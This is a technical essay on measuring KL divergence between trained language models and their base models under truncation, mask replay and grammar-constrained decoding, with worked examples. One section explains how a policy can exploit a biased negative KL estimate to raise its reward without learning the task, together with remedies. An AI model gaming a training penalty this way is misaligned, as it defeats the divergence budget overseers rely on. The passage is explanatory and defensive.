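Softmax gives every token a positive probability under both models, so the log ratio is always finite. If the base model's logits span a range R over a vocabulary of M tokens, its least likely token has a probability of at least e^(−R)/M, and the KL divergence at one step is at most R + ln M. For R = 30 and a vocabulary of 50,000, this bound is 40.8 nats, no matter how far training has moved the system. If output length is capped, the divergence over whole outputs is also finite.

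The raw divergence also doesn't depend on decoder settings. Developers who offer a model through an API often let customers choose the temperature and the nucleus threshold, so the model has no single sampled distribution to measure. Two systems can be compared on the same scale using their raw distributions, even if they run with different decoders.

A limit on the raw distributions can also cover decoders chosen later. Suppose that at some step the trained model and its base give every token probabilities within a factor of e^ε of each other. If a mask keeps the same tokens in both models, the total probabilities of those tokens also differ by at most a factor of e^ε, so each token's renormalized probabilities differ by at most a factor of e^(2ε). This holds for any such mask. If both models run at temperature T, the same argument gives e^(2ε/T).

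This guarantee requires a limit on the max-divergence in both directions, which a limit on KL doesn't provide. Suppose training changes the four-token base distribution (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) to a policy of (0.45, 0.25, 0.15, 0.15). The KL divergence of the policy from the base is 0.07 nats. If a grammar then allows only the last two tokens, C and D, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25 under the base and 0.5 each under the policy, and the divergence doubles to 0.14 nats.

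### Truncated samples scored with raw probabilities

In training, programs usually estimate the divergence from samples. The simplest estimator adds up ln(trained/base) over the tokens of an output. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a study of KL penalties in reinforcement learning, calls it K1. One sampled token per step is enough for an unbiased estimate, as the RLHF Book's *Q&A 2* explains, so the program doesn't have to sum over the vocabulary. But the tokens have to be sampled from the distribution in the numerator. If the decoder truncates and the program then scores the tokens with raw probabilities, the estimate is wrong, as the table shows for the policy above.

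| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base, raw | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Policy, raw | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| ln(policy/base) | −0.11 | −0.18 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Policy under top-2 | 0.643 | 0.357 | 0 | 0 |

Weighting the log ratios by the policy's raw probabilities gives the true KL, +0.07. Only token D contributes positively, and top-2 sampling never draws it. The average log ratio over the sampled tokens is therefore −0.13, and more samples won't correct this error.

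To see what the program has measured, let p be the policy, b the base, q the truncated policy, and b_S the base renormalized over the policy's kept set S. Let Z_p and Z_b be the raw probabilities that the policy and the base give to S. Since p(v) = Z_p × q(v) on S,

average under q of ln(p/b) = KL(q‖b_S) + ln(Z_p/Z_b).

In the example, the first term is 0.0007 and the second is ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how much probability the policy has moved out of its own kept set.

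A negative estimate from a small batch doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Ten draws from the raw policy all miss D 20% of the time, and their average then can't be above zero. But with correct sampling, the average over thousands of draws should be positive.

During training, the policy can exploit this error. In 2024, the *Training FAQ* for TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models, explained how. The total reward is R = r − β × KL, so a negative KL estimate adds to the reward, and exploiting it can be much easier than learning the task. With β = 0.1, an output of 100 tokens like the one in the example would add 1.3 to the reward, although its true divergence should lower the reward by 0.7. For comparison, a correct answer in the mathematics tasks of *A Comedy of Estimators* earns a reward of 1.

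The policy can receive this bonus without changing its text. One of Hugging Face's cases is a minimum length, which makes the decoder ignore the end token until the output is long enough. Let D be the end token again, and suppose the policy halves the base's probabilities for A, B and C and gives the remaining 0.525 to D. While the decoder forbids D, the policy generates text with the same probabilities as the base would under the same rule. Yet K1 gives −0.69 nats per token, while the true divergence is +0.91. The estimate falls without limit as the probability of D approaches 1.

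(The 2024 text has this case backwards, with a low probability for the end token and high ones for the rest. A forum post, *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, quotes an older version that has it the right way round. The older version also lists a third case, in which the program scores the padding after a finished output as if the model had written it.)

KL(q‖b_S) is never negative and Z_b is at most 1, so the average can't be lower than ln Z_p. The limits on the kept mass from the previous section therefore also limit the bonus, except under a grammar mask or a minimum length, where the kept mass can be arbitrarily small.

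Many programs use a different estimator, K3, which is r − 1 − ln r for each token, with r = base/trained. Under correct sampling, it has the same average as K1 and a lower variance. K3 is never negative, which removes the bonus but also means that a negative average can no longer reveal the error. On the top-2 samples, K3 averages 0.01 nats, which looks plausible but is only a seventh of the true value.

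Truncation can also change the direction in which a penalty pushes the model. *A Comedy of Estimators* examines K1 and K3 both as part of the reward and as a term in the training loss, and finds that only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average. K1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it does nothing except add noise. That result assumes samples from the policy itself. If the samples come from a fixed kept set S instead, the average gradient is

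Σ (p(v)/Z_p) × ∇ ln p(v) = ∇ ln Z_p, summing over v in S.

The penalty is meant to keep the policy near the base model, but it rewards the policy for moving probability out of the kept set and into the tail. This happens because lowering Z_p lowers the loss.

Hugging Face's remedy was to sample from the raw distribution during training, with top-k off, top-p at 1 and no minimum length. It also recommended a KL between 0 and 10. As of July 2026, *PPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for a common reinforcement learning algorithm, still defines the total reward as the score minus β times the summed KL, and says this total should keep rising if training works. The total would also rise if the policy were exploiting a negative KL estimate, so users need to check the score and the KL separately, both of which the trainer logs.

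### Training with truncation switched off

*Stale but Stable* follows the same policy in a much larger setup. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, one group of processors generates responses while another updates the model, so the version that generated a response is usually some updates behind the version being trained on it. The training program corrects for this by dividing each token's probability under the new version by its probability under the old one. This correction requires absolute continuity, which truncation can break. The researchers turned truncation off instead of keeping it and replaying its masks in training.

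They report a KL on the order of 0.001 between the trainer and the generating engine, with temperature 1, top-p 1 and no top-k. Both run recent versions of the same policy, so this KL reflects the delay between versions and numerical differences between the two software engines. It doesn't measure how far training has moved the policy from the base. If 0.001 is an average per token, it adds up to about 10 nats over a 10,000-token response.

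The paper gives the temperature as 0.95 in its main text and 1.0 in its appendix. We can't tell from the KL figure which is right, because in the four-token example, sampling at 0.95 and scoring at 1 would add only about 0.0005 nats per token.

Training could still be unstable with full support. In one run, where the generating version could be eight updates behind the version being trained, the benchmark score peaked near 0.34 and then fell to about 0.14. The researchers ran each configuration only once and report no matching runs with truncation. The paper is good evidence that a large model can be trained without truncation, but it can't show how much harm truncation would have done.

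### Summing over the whole vocabulary

A program can also compute the KL sum over all tokens at each position, which removes the noise from drawing a single token. In the example, the log ratio of one sampled token has a standard deviation of 0.43 nats, six times the true KL, so reducing the standard error to 0.01 nats takes about 1,900 draws. The full sum is exact and never negative.

Measuring against the full model still requires correct sampling, because the text before each position comes from the decoder. If the decoder truncates, the program computes the right divergence at each step but averages it over texts from the wrong distribution. The result is finite and may be useful, but it depends on the decoder settings and isn't the KL divergence between the two raw distributions over whole outputs.

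The full sum also takes a lot of memory. *Stale but Stable* limits responses to 32,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and four bytes per probability, storing one model's probabilities for a response of that length takes 6.4 gigabytes, and a comparison needs two such tables. Using only the most probable tokens (the head) saves memory, but what the program measures then depends on how it treats the remaining tokens (the tail).

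Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) tested two treatments in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*. They trained "lenses", small decoders that turn a model's internal state at some layer into a prediction of the next token. The training loss was KL(P‖Q), where P is the model's final distribution and Q is the lens's prediction.

Pettyjohn and colleagues reduce computation with a loss that keeps only the k tokens to which the model gives the highest probability and renormalizes both distributions over them. On GPT-2 Small with k = 256, this loss reduced peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 gigabytes and made training 1.59 times as fast. The full KL at the last layer rose from 0.043 to 0.054, and the loss performed poorly at early layers. They state explicitly that this loss has a different objective from the full KL. It trains the lens to match the model's relative probabilities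 among the top k tokens and ignores how much probability either distribution gives to other tokens.

Their second loss corrects for the missing tail. It computes the head exactly, without renormalizing it, and draws a few tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. Each drawn token is weighted by P(v) divided by the probability of drawing it, a technique called importance sampling. On average, the gradients then equal those of the full KL.

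The four-token example shows how much the treatment of the tail matters. P is the policy, Q is the base, and the head consists of tokens A and B.

| Calculation | Result in nats | Quantity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four tokens | 0.072 | KL |
| Head only, raw probabilities | −0.093 | not a divergence |
| Head only, both renormalized | 0.0007 | KL between the renormalized heads |
| Head, with C and D merged into one token | 0.029 | a lower bound on KL |
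| Head, plus one weighted draw from the tail | −0.093 or 0.237, average 0.072 | KL, on average |

Merging the tail into one token is a compromise that takes little compute and never overstates the full KL divergence, since merging outcomes cannot increase it. The result is never negative, and it reflects probability that moves from the head to the tail but not changes within the tail. A weighted draw is correct on average, but individual estimates are noisy, as the last row shows. For a divergence budget, the renormalized head is the most misleading choice, because a system could move most of its probability into the tail and still score close to zero.

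### The raw model is not what people use

The main objection to using raw distributions is that hardly anyone deploys a model without truncation. If the example policy and its base both use top-2 sampling, users see only A and B, and the divergence between the two sampled distributions is 0.0007 nats. The raw divergence is a hundred times larger because it includes a change in D that users never see. Some critics also argue that the tail is an artefact of softmax. The raw divergence can also understate the difference between sampled distributions, as it did for the two nearly identical models in the previous section whose nuclei differed by one token.

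Defenders of the raw distribution can reply that the decoder's effect should be reported separately. The decoder already computes the kept mass Z to renormalize, so it can log −ln Z at every step with almost no extra computation. For the example policy under top-2, this is −ln 0.70, or 0.36 nats. A developer could then report 0.07 nats for training and 0.36 for decoding, and update only the second figure when the decoder changes.

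These two figures don't add up to the divergence of the sampled policy from the raw base, which is 0.22 nats. The first is an average over the raw policy's tokens and the second an average over the sampled ones. To get figures that add up, both have to be averages over the sampled tokens:

KL(q‖b) = average under q of ln(p/b) − ln Z_p = −0.133 + 0.357 = 0.224.

The first term is the K1 estimate that we earlier saw is wrong as a measure of the KL divergence between the raw models. Adding −ln Z_p to it gives the correct divergence of the deployed system from the raw base. *Stale but Stable* similarly splits its log ratio into one part from policy updates and one from differences between the engines. The two parts add up exactly to the log ratio because both refer to the same sampled token.

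Reporting the two figures separately answers the objection only if the raw base model is an acceptable reference. If people came to trust the base while it ran with top-2 truncation, and the new system runs without truncation, the new system produces tokens the trusted one never did. Readers can't tell this from either figure, because neither depends on which tokens the base's decoder removed.

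## Measuring against the distribution actually sampled

Testers, benchmark authors and users rarely see a model's raw distribution. They see text sampled through a decoder, so any evidence that a base model behaves well is evidence about its sampled distribution. This is the best argument for using the sampled distribution as the reference. If the four-token base had always run with top-2 sampling, one in five tokens drawn from its raw distribution would be a C or a D, which nobody had ever seen the base produce. No test of the base would have covered such text, so on this view the infinite divergence from the top-2 version is correct.

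There is also some reason to think the raw tail is a by-product of training and doesn't reflect what the model has learned about language.

### The tail as smoothing

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, attribute the low-probability tail to the training loss. The loss for each word of the training text is −ln of the probability that the model gave to that word. It grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a model that gave zero probability to even one word in the text would have an infinite loss. Training often uses each text only once, so every step brings new text in which such a word could appear. The model can avoid an infinite loss by giving every word a little probability.

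Hewitt and colleagues therefore write the model's next-word distribution as a mixture:

p(v) = λ × true(v) + (1 − λ) × u(v).

Here "true" is the distribution that the training text comes from, u is a smoothing distribution that is nearly uniform over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1 (the paper gives 0.8 as an example of a lower limit). Truncation is meant to undo the smoothing by estimating which words have positive probability under the true distribution. A word with zero true probability gets about (1 − λ)/M from the smoothing term, where M is the vocabulary size. With λ = 0.8 and 50,000 words, this is about four in a million for each such word, but up to 20% for all of them together.

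They illustrate the damage with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous four. Smoothed with a uniform distribution, the model writes coherently until it draws a word that never followed the previous four in its data. It then has no counts for the new context, so it draws from the uniform distribution alone and produces a string of unrelated words.

If this account is right, a raw divergence partly measures changes in the smoothing. Suppose training leaves the true component unchanged but raises the weight of the smoothing term from 1% to 5%. The raw KL between the models before and after training is about 0.04 nats per token, or 41 nats over 1,000 tokens, four times the earlier estimated budget for an entire response. Yet a decoder that removed the smoothing exactly would produce practically the same text from both models.

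Hewitt and colleagues call the mixture an idealized assumption, and real decoders don't remove the smoothing exactly. After the word "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so a nucleus of 0.95 removes every other word. A nucleus can cut a word with a probability of 4%, ten thousand times the most the smoothing term could have given it in the calculation above. Hewitt and colleagues' method, η-sampling, cuts a word only if its probability is below both a fixed threshold and a second threshold that falls as the distribution gets flatter. Even so, the true distribution may give some words arbitrarily small probabilities, and no truncation rule can guarantee to keep them all.

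The smoothing account therefore supports using a truncated reference only to the extent that the truncation is accurate. The argument from testing doesn't need the truncation to be accurate, because it depends only on which outputs the decoder allowed.

### Mask replay

Mask replay applies one recorded set of tokens to both models, which avoids the infinite divergence that can arise when each is truncated separately. DeepSeek (2025) calls this method "Keep Sampling Mask" in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2.

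DeepSeek generates a large batch of responses with one version of the policy and then takes several gradient steps on that batch, so the new policy soon differs from the old one that wrote the text. The trainer corrects for this with importance sampling, using the ratio of new to old probabilities described earlier. DeepSeek also wants to generate with top-p or top-k, so that extremely unlikely tokens don't become training targets, but truncation breaks the absolute continuity that this ratio requires. Mask replay restores it as follows:

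1. The inference engine samples each token from the truncated old policy and records the set S of tokens that the rule kept at that position.
2. The trainer runs the new policy on the same text and computes the logits for the whole vocabulary.
3. The trainer sets the logit of every token outside S to −∞.
4. The softmax renormalizes, so each token in S gets the probability p_new(v)/Z_new, where Z_new is the raw probability that the new policy gives to S.
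5. The trainer divides this by the probability with which the engine drew the token, p_old(v)/Z_old.

In the table, the old policy is the four-token base with a nucleus of 0.9, and the new policy is (0.45, 0.25, 0.15, 0.15).

| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old policy, sampled | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0 |
| New policy, raw | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Ratio without replay | 0.855 | 0.792 | 0.950 | infinite |
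| New policy, old mask replayed | 0.529 | 0.294 | 0.176 | 0 |
| Ratio with replay | 1.006 | 0.931 | 1.118 | not needed |

The infinite ratio never occurs in training, because the old policy never samples D. However, the ratio should average 1 over the old policy's samples, and without replay it averages only 0.85, because those samples exclude D, to which the new policy gives probability 0.15. With replay, both distributions have the same support, so every ratio between them is finite, the average is 1, and the KL divergence is finite in both directions.

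Replay also removes ∇ ln Z, the bias that truncated samples add to the average gradient of ln p(v). Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, prove that renormalizing over S subtracts exactly this term. They also show that importance weights can't remove it. For an unchanged policy, the ratio of raw to truncated probability is Z for every kept token, so the weights only multiply the bias by Z, which is close to 1 for most nuclei.

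DeepSeek reports that the mismatch destabilizes training, and that top-p combined with mask replay keeps the model from mixing languages. It gives no figures for either claim and no matching run without the mask, so we can't separate the effect of the mask from that of top-p.

*MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's 2026 technical report on a large reasoning model, describes the same method and credits DeepSeek. The third step above comes from this report, since DeepSeek says only that it applies the masks to the new policy. Microsoft AI samples with top-p set to 0.97. When its researchers let gradients flow through the logits of tokens that top-p had excluded, training could diverge within a few steps. Replaying the mask substantially reduced the divergence between policies. They give no measurements for this either, though a failure within a few steps is unlikely to be noise. They also found top-p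 about as effective as a special reward at preventing stray foreign words, which suggests that top-p may partly explain DeepSeek's language result.

Replay requires storing which tokens were kept at each position. Microsoft AI's vocabulary has 200,019 tokens, so a mask with one bit per token takes 25 kilobytes per position, or 3.2 gigabytes for a response of 128,000 tokens. A list of the kept tokens takes much less space when the nucleus is small, which is consistent with the finding that larger nuclei increased the overhead of transferring the masks.

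In their experiments, Wang and colleagues avoid storing masks by having the trainer apply the same truncation rule to its own logits. This works because they take only one gradient step per batch. Even then, small numerical differences between the engine and the trainer put about 0.06% of sampled tokens outside the recomputed set. At that rate, a 2,000-token response would have a 70% chance of containing at least one zero-probability token, so the trainer adds the sampled token to the set whenever it is missing. Microsoft AI's trainer can be up to 40 gradient steps ahead of the policy that generated a response, so a recomputed set would probably be wrong more often.

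### Temperature and reported log-probabilities

To reproduce the sampled distribution, a trainer also has to apply the sampling temperature. Wang and colleagues recommend dividing the trainer's logits by T before the softmax. Dividing the log-probabilities by T works only if the trainer then renormalizes. In the four-token example at T = 0.5, dividing A's log-probability, ln 0.50, by 0.5 gives ln 0.25, but the decoder draws A with probability 0.685. If the decoder also truncates, the trainer can apply the temperature and the recorded mask in either order.

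Wang and colleagues surveyed training frameworks, inference engines, technical reports and public recipes. Of the 55 entries that disclosed how they sample during training, 7 did not correct for a mismatch between sampler and trainer. One framework, ROLL, samples at a temperature of 0.95 with top-p and top-k but doesn't divide the trainer's logits by that temperature.

Temperature alone is easier to correct than truncation, because a tempered distribution keeps every token. The ratio of raw to tempered probability is always finite and averages 1 over the tempered samples, so exact importance weights remove the bias. But many trainers clip large ratios, which brings back part of the bias.

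In a divergence budget, the reference includes the temperature at which people used the base. Suppose they used the four-token base at T = 0.5, and a developer now runs the same weights at T = 1. The new sampled distribution diverges from the old one by 0.13 nats per token, even though the raw distributions are identical. If the tested system is the right reference, the 0.13 nats should count, since users will see rare tokens more often than before.

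The trainer also needs the probability that the old policy gave to each token. It can recompute this or take it from the inference engine. *Stale but Stable* argues that importance sampling requires the engine's value, because recomputing hides the numerical differences between engine and trainer. In its runs with a short delay between generation and training, switching to the engine's values raised the variance of the log ratio from 0.00026 to 0.00032, because the ratio then included the differences that recomputing had hidden.

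But the engine may return log-probabilities from the wrong distribution. According to Wang and colleagues, vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, by default returns log-probabilities from before truncation. The table shows the ratio a trainer would compute for an unchanged policy when the kept mass is 0.95.

| Value from the engine | Trainer without mask | Trainer with mask |
| --- | --- | --- |
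| Before truncation | 1 | 1.053 |
| After truncation | 0.95 | 1 |

The correct ratio is 1, since the policy hasn't changed. A trainer that ignores truncation on both sides also gets 1, so the ratio can't be used to detect that the samples came from a different distribution. Applying the mask on only one side shifts the log ratio by 0.05 nats per token, or 51 nats over 1,000 tokens if the kept mass is the same at every token. This shift can also affect which responses a trainer uses. DeepSeek discards a response with a below-average reward if its average log ratio, computed with the engine's probabilities, passes a threshold. A trainer that adds mask replay therefore has to check that the engine returns processed probabilities, or divide the raw ones by the kept mass.

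### Changes outside the mask

Mask replay keeps the divergence finite by ignoring every token outside the recorded set, and this can hide a very large change. Suppose the old nucleus held A, B and C, and the new policy is (0.05, 0.03, 0.015, 0.905). The new policy gives each of the three kept tokens a tenth of its old probability. Renormalizing them gives 0.526, 0.316 and 0.158, exactly as before, so the masked divergence is zero. The raw divergence is

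KL(new‖old) = 0.095 × ln 0.1 + 0.905 × ln(0.905/0.05) ≈ 2.4 nats.

Users wouldn't see output from the renormalized policy either. With a nucleus of 0.9, the new policy keeps only D, so the deployed system would produce D every time, and the old system never produced D. The divergence between the two sampled distributions is therefore infinite in both directions, while the masked divergence is zero. Mask replay measures how much the new policy changed the relative probabilities of the tokens the old decoder allowed, not the divergence between the two sampled distributions.

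The same problem can affect a KL penalty meant to keep the policy near a fixed reference model. DeepSeek's training objective includes such a penalty, but its description of the masks mentions only the old and new policies, not the reference model. Suppose the policy above generates the next batch, so that the recorded set at this position is D alone. If the trainer masks the reference model too, both models give D a probability of 1 and the KL is zero. If the reference model stays unmasked, the KL is −ln 0.05, or 3.0 nats. In both cases the KL has no gradient at this position, because the policy's masked probability for D is 1 whatever its weights are. A penalty in the reward would lower the score of the whole response, but the training signal could act only at other positions.

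Truncation often leaves a single token. In the engine comparison described earlier, most tokens had a probability above 0.99, so a nucleus of 0.97 keeps only one token at those positions. At those positions, the masked divergence is zero however much the new policy has changed.

Defenders of mask replay can answer that training with it wouldn't produce the shift in the example, because tokens outside the mask receive no direct gradient. Wang and colleagues derive the update. When the engine draws token y and the response has an advantage a (its reward relative to the average), a gradient step changes the logit of each token v in proportion to

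a × (1 − q(v)) if v is y, and −a × q(v) otherwise,

where q is the new policy renormalized over S. Since q is zero outside S, D's logit doesn't move. Without replay, the raw probability p(v) takes the place of q(v), and every response with a negative advantage raises D's logit.

Replay also makes the changes to the kept logits add up to zero, so A, B and C can't all fall together. The shift in the example requires all three to fall by 5.2 relative to D. If only these direct updates act, D's probability can rise from 5% to at most 5.6%, which it reaches when the three kept logits are equal.

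This is a good answer for a single position whose logits can move independently, as the derivation assumes, but a network uses the same weights at every position. If D is rewarded in other contexts, where it lies inside the nucleus, the update may raise its probability here too. The masked objective has no term to push that probability back down, whereas a penalty on the full raw KL would have one.

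The masks also change during training. Once D is probable enough to enter the nucleus, the engine starts to sample it, and training can reinforce it directly. Each ratio compares the policy with a recent version of itself, so many small changes can add up to a large distance from the base model.

The answer also doesn't cover systems trained in some other way. A divergence budget has to apply to those too, and for them a masked divergence of zero is no evidence that the tail is unchanged.

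Developers can detect most such shifts by logging Z_new, which the trainer can compute from the full logits before it applies the mask. In the example, Z_new falls from 0.95 to 0.095. If we treat "inside S" and "outside S" as two outcomes, the KL between their new and old probabilities is 2.4 nats, which is the whole raw divergence because only one token lies outside S. With more tokens outside, this KL would not include changes in their probabilities relative to each other.

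Grammar masks largely avoid the problem because a grammar forbids the same tokens after the same text whichever model is running. Both models therefore have the same kept set, and any probability that a model shifts to forbidden tokens is removed before sampling. If both systems use the same token mask and no other truncation, the renormalized divergence at each step is exactly the divergence between their sampled distributions.

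## Measuring against the model conditioned on the constraint

Two models under the same grammar mask are easy to compare, but masking token by token can change which valid outputs a model is more likely to produce. This also affects the reference model if it is masked.

The alternative is the conditional target, which is the raw distribution over whole outputs, restricted to the valid ones and renormalized once. We would get this distribution by drawing complete outputs from the raw model and throwing away every invalid one. If P is the raw distribution and P(valid) is the total raw probability of all valid outputs, then

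C(y) = P(y)/P(valid) if y is valid, and C(y) = 0 otherwise.

Conditioning on the constraint raises the probability of every valid output by the same factor. If one valid output is ten times as likely as another under the raw model, it is also ten times as likely under the conditional target. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) makes this property the goal of constrained decoding, because a decoder that satisfies it enforces the grammar without otherwise distorting the model's distribution.

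### Avoidable distortion and the price of the constraint

Let Q be any distribution that produces only valid outputs. Since P(y) = P(valid) × C(y) for each of these outputs, the earlier identity for a single step carries over to whole outputs, with P(valid) in place of Z:

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖C) − ln P(valid).

The term KL(Q‖C) is avoidable distortion, which is zero when Q equals the conditional target. The term −ln P(valid) is the price of the constraint, and every system that obeys the grammar has to pay it. Max-divergence splits in the same way, because P(valid) doesn't depend on the output:

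D∞(Q‖P) = D∞(Q‖C) − ln P(valid).

By either measure, no distribution over valid outputs is closer to the raw model than C. If the raw model produces valid JSON one time in a hundred, a system that always produces valid JSON has a divergence of at least 4.6 nats from the raw model, but its divergence from C can be as small as we like.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example adapted from Park and colleagues' 2024 work on grammar-aligned decoding. A model writes five bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The grammar accepts 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1, so 17 of the 32 possible strings are valid.

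| Distribution | Probability of 00000 | Probability of each string starting with 1 | KL from raw | KL from conditional target | Max-divergence from raw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional target | 1/17 | 1/17 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Token masking | 1/2 | 1/32 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 2.77 |

The mask leaves the probabilities of the first bit unchanged, since both 0 and 1 can begin a valid string. After a 0, it forces the other four bits, so the model generates 00000 half the time. The kept mass is 1/2 at each forced step, which makes 00000 16 times as likely as under the raw model and puts the max-divergence at ln 16, or 2.77 nats. Strings that start with 1 keep their raw probability and contribute nothing to the KL divergence from the raw model, which is therefore half of 2.77, or 1.39 nats. Conditioning the raw model on the constraint would give a KL divergence of ln(32/17), or 0.63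 nats, so masking adds 0.75.

### Why token masking errs

A mask ignores how likely the model is to complete a prefix that the grammar allows. Write h(prefix) for the completion probability, the chance that the raw model, continuing freely from that prefix, ends with a valid output. By Bayes' rule, the conditional target chooses the next token v with probability

C(v | prefix) = p(v | prefix) × h(prefix followed by v) / h(prefix).

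Multiplying these factors over a whole output cancels every completion probability except the first and last. The first, for the empty prefix, is P(valid), and the last is 1 for a valid output. The product is then P(y)/P(valid), the probability of y under the conditional target, so a decoder that knew h could sample exactly from that target one token at a time. Alpay and Senturk identify this correction as a Doob h-transform, a standard way to condition a random process on a future event.

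In the five-bit example, the completion probability is 17/32 before the first bit. It falls to 1/16 if the first bit is 0 and rises to 1 if the first bit is 1. The corrected probability of starting with 0 is therefore 1/2 × (1/16)/(17/32) = 1/17, and no later step needs correction.

All the avoidable distortion from masking occurs at that first bit, where the mask removes nothing and the kept mass Z is 1. A developer who logged −ln Z would therefore see zero divergence at the step that causes the distortion, and 0.69 nats at each of the four steps after it.

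The distortion also depends on the order in which the model writes the bits. If it wrote the same five bits from right to left, the mask would allow either value for the first four it wrote, then force the last one (the leftmost) to be 1 unless the other four were all 0. The string 00000 would then have a probability of 1/32, and the avoidable distortion would be only 0.02 nats. The conditional target is the same in both orders because it depends only on the raw probabilities of whole strings.

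Alpay and Senturk prove that masking agrees with conditioning at a given prefix exactly when every allowed token has the same completion probability. If Γ is the largest completion probability among the allowed tokens divided by the smallest, the KL divergence of the masked next-token distribution from the conditioned one is at most ln Γ at that step. At the first of the five bits, the bound is ln 16, or 2.77 nats, and the actual divergence is 0.75 nats.

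In the paper's example, the only valid outputs are "a" and "ba". The model starts with "a" 60% of the time and "b" 40% of the time. The probability of then completing a valid output is 10% after "a" and 1% after "b". Masking invalid tokens leaves the probability of starting with "b" at 40%, while conditioning on a valid output lowers it to 6.25%.

This also happens with real code. Li and colleagues asked a model to compute the rank of a matrix with version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model's most likely function was matrix_rank, which no longer exists in that version, and its second most likely was linalg.matrix_rank, which is available. The mask allowed the first token "matrix" because other functions, such as matrix_power, start with it. The model picked this token 60% of the time and then gave 99.6% probability to the forbidden continuation "rank".

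| Function | Valid | Raw model | Token masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| matrix_rank | no | 57.44% | 0 |
| linalg.matrix_rank | yes | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| matrix_power | yes | 0.20% | 57.70% |

The raw model assigns linalg.matrix_rank 96 times the probability of matrix_power, and the conditional target would preserve that ratio. Masking instead makes matrix_power almost three times as likely as linalg.matrix_rank, even though matrix_power doesn't compute a rank.

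### How large the distortion can get

Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, prove that no general limit exists. Their construction uses two tokens, X and Y, and outputs of length two, of which only YY is invalid. The model writes Y first with probability b, and after Y it almost always writes another Y.

| Output | Raw model | Conditional target as ε → 0 | Token masking |
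| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XX | (1 − b)/2 | 1/2 | (1 − b)/2 |
| XY | (1 − b)/2 | 1/2 | (1 − b)/2 |
| YX | b × ε | 0 | b |
| YY | b × (1 − ε) | 0 | 0 |

The mask allows Y as a first token because YX is valid, then forces X as the second. As ε goes to zero, KL(conditional target‖masking) approaches ln(1/(1 − b)). This limit is 4.6 nats for b = 0.99 and grows without bound as b approaches 1. Ye and colleagues describe the bias as universal, but the theorem establishes only that such a model exists for each amount of invalid probability. If every allowed token had the same completion probability, masking would cause no distortion, even if the raw model rarely produced a valid output.

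The divergence of the conditional target from the masked distribution, KL(conditional target‖masking), is at most −ln P(valid), which is also the divergence of the conditional target from the unconstrained model. Let W be the product of the probability masses that the mask keeps at each step of a valid output y. Masking multiplies the raw probability of y by 1/W and conditioning multiplies it by 1/P(valid), so C(y)/masked(y) = W/P(valid), where C is the conditional target. Since W is at most 1, the log of this ratio never exceeds −ln P(valid), and neither does its average under C, which is the divergence. The two-token example approaches this bound.

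The opposite direction, which the decomposition uses, has no such ceiling. In the two-token example,

KL(masking‖conditional target) = b × ln(1/ε) + ln P(valid),

which grows without limit as ε falls, even if b is small. Suppose b = 0.01 and ε is one in a million. The grammar then rejects only 1% of what the raw model writes. The raw model produces YX once in a hundred million outputs, and so does the conditional target, almost exactly. Masking produces it once in a hundred. The KL divergence is only 0.13 nats, but the max-divergence is 13.8. A grammar that nearly always leaves the model alone can still make a very rare output common if the output is the only valid way to finish a prefix that the model often writes.

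### Estimating the distortion from kept masses

P(valid) is a sum over all valid outputs, which is far too many to add up. A developer can estimate it by drawing raw outputs and counting the valid ones, but the kept masses also provide an estimate. As Ye and colleagues' proof shows, the average of W over masked outputs equals P(valid). Combining this with the sum of −ln Z along an output gives

KL(masking‖conditional target) = ln(average of W) − average of ln W,

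with both averages over masked outputs. In the five-bit example, W is 1/16 half the time and 1 otherwise. The average of W is 17/32, the average of ln W is −1.39, and the formula gives the same 0.75 nats as before. A decoder that already logs its kept masses can therefore split its divergence from the raw model into price and avoidable distortion without any extra model calls.

The formula also shows that avoidable distortion depends on how much W varies between outputs. A grammar that forces every output to begin with the same unlikely string makes W small for all of them. This increases the unavoidable divergence from the unconstrained model but adds no avoidable distortion.

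However, a small sample can badly underestimate the distortion. In the two-token example with b = 0.99, 99% of masked outputs have W = ε, and the other 1% have W = 1. A sample of 50 outputs contains none with W = 1 about 60% of the time. In those cases W looks constant and the estimated distortion is zero.

### Sampling from the conditional target

Rejection sampling is the simplest way to sample exactly from the conditioned model. It draws complete outputs from the raw model until one is valid, which takes 1/P(valid) attempts on average. The five-bit example needs fewer than two attempts, but a constraint with −ln P(valid) = 6.9 nats needs about a thousand.

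Ye and colleagues' method, DISC, samples outputs with the mask applied and accepts each with probability W. Accepted outputs follow the conditional target exactly, but each draw is accepted with probability P(valid), so the method needs as many attempts on average as plain rejection. Unlike plain rejection, after K failures DISC draws K more masked outputs and picks one with probability proportional to W, so it always returns a valid output.

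The proof for DISC bounds KL(conditional target‖DISC). With K = 4, the bound for the five-bit example is 0.03 nats, compared with 0.47 nats for masking in the same direction, and DISC uses about two draws on average. When P(valid) is 1%, the bound for K = 4 is about 17 nats, which isn't useful because plain masking can't exceed 4.6 nats there.

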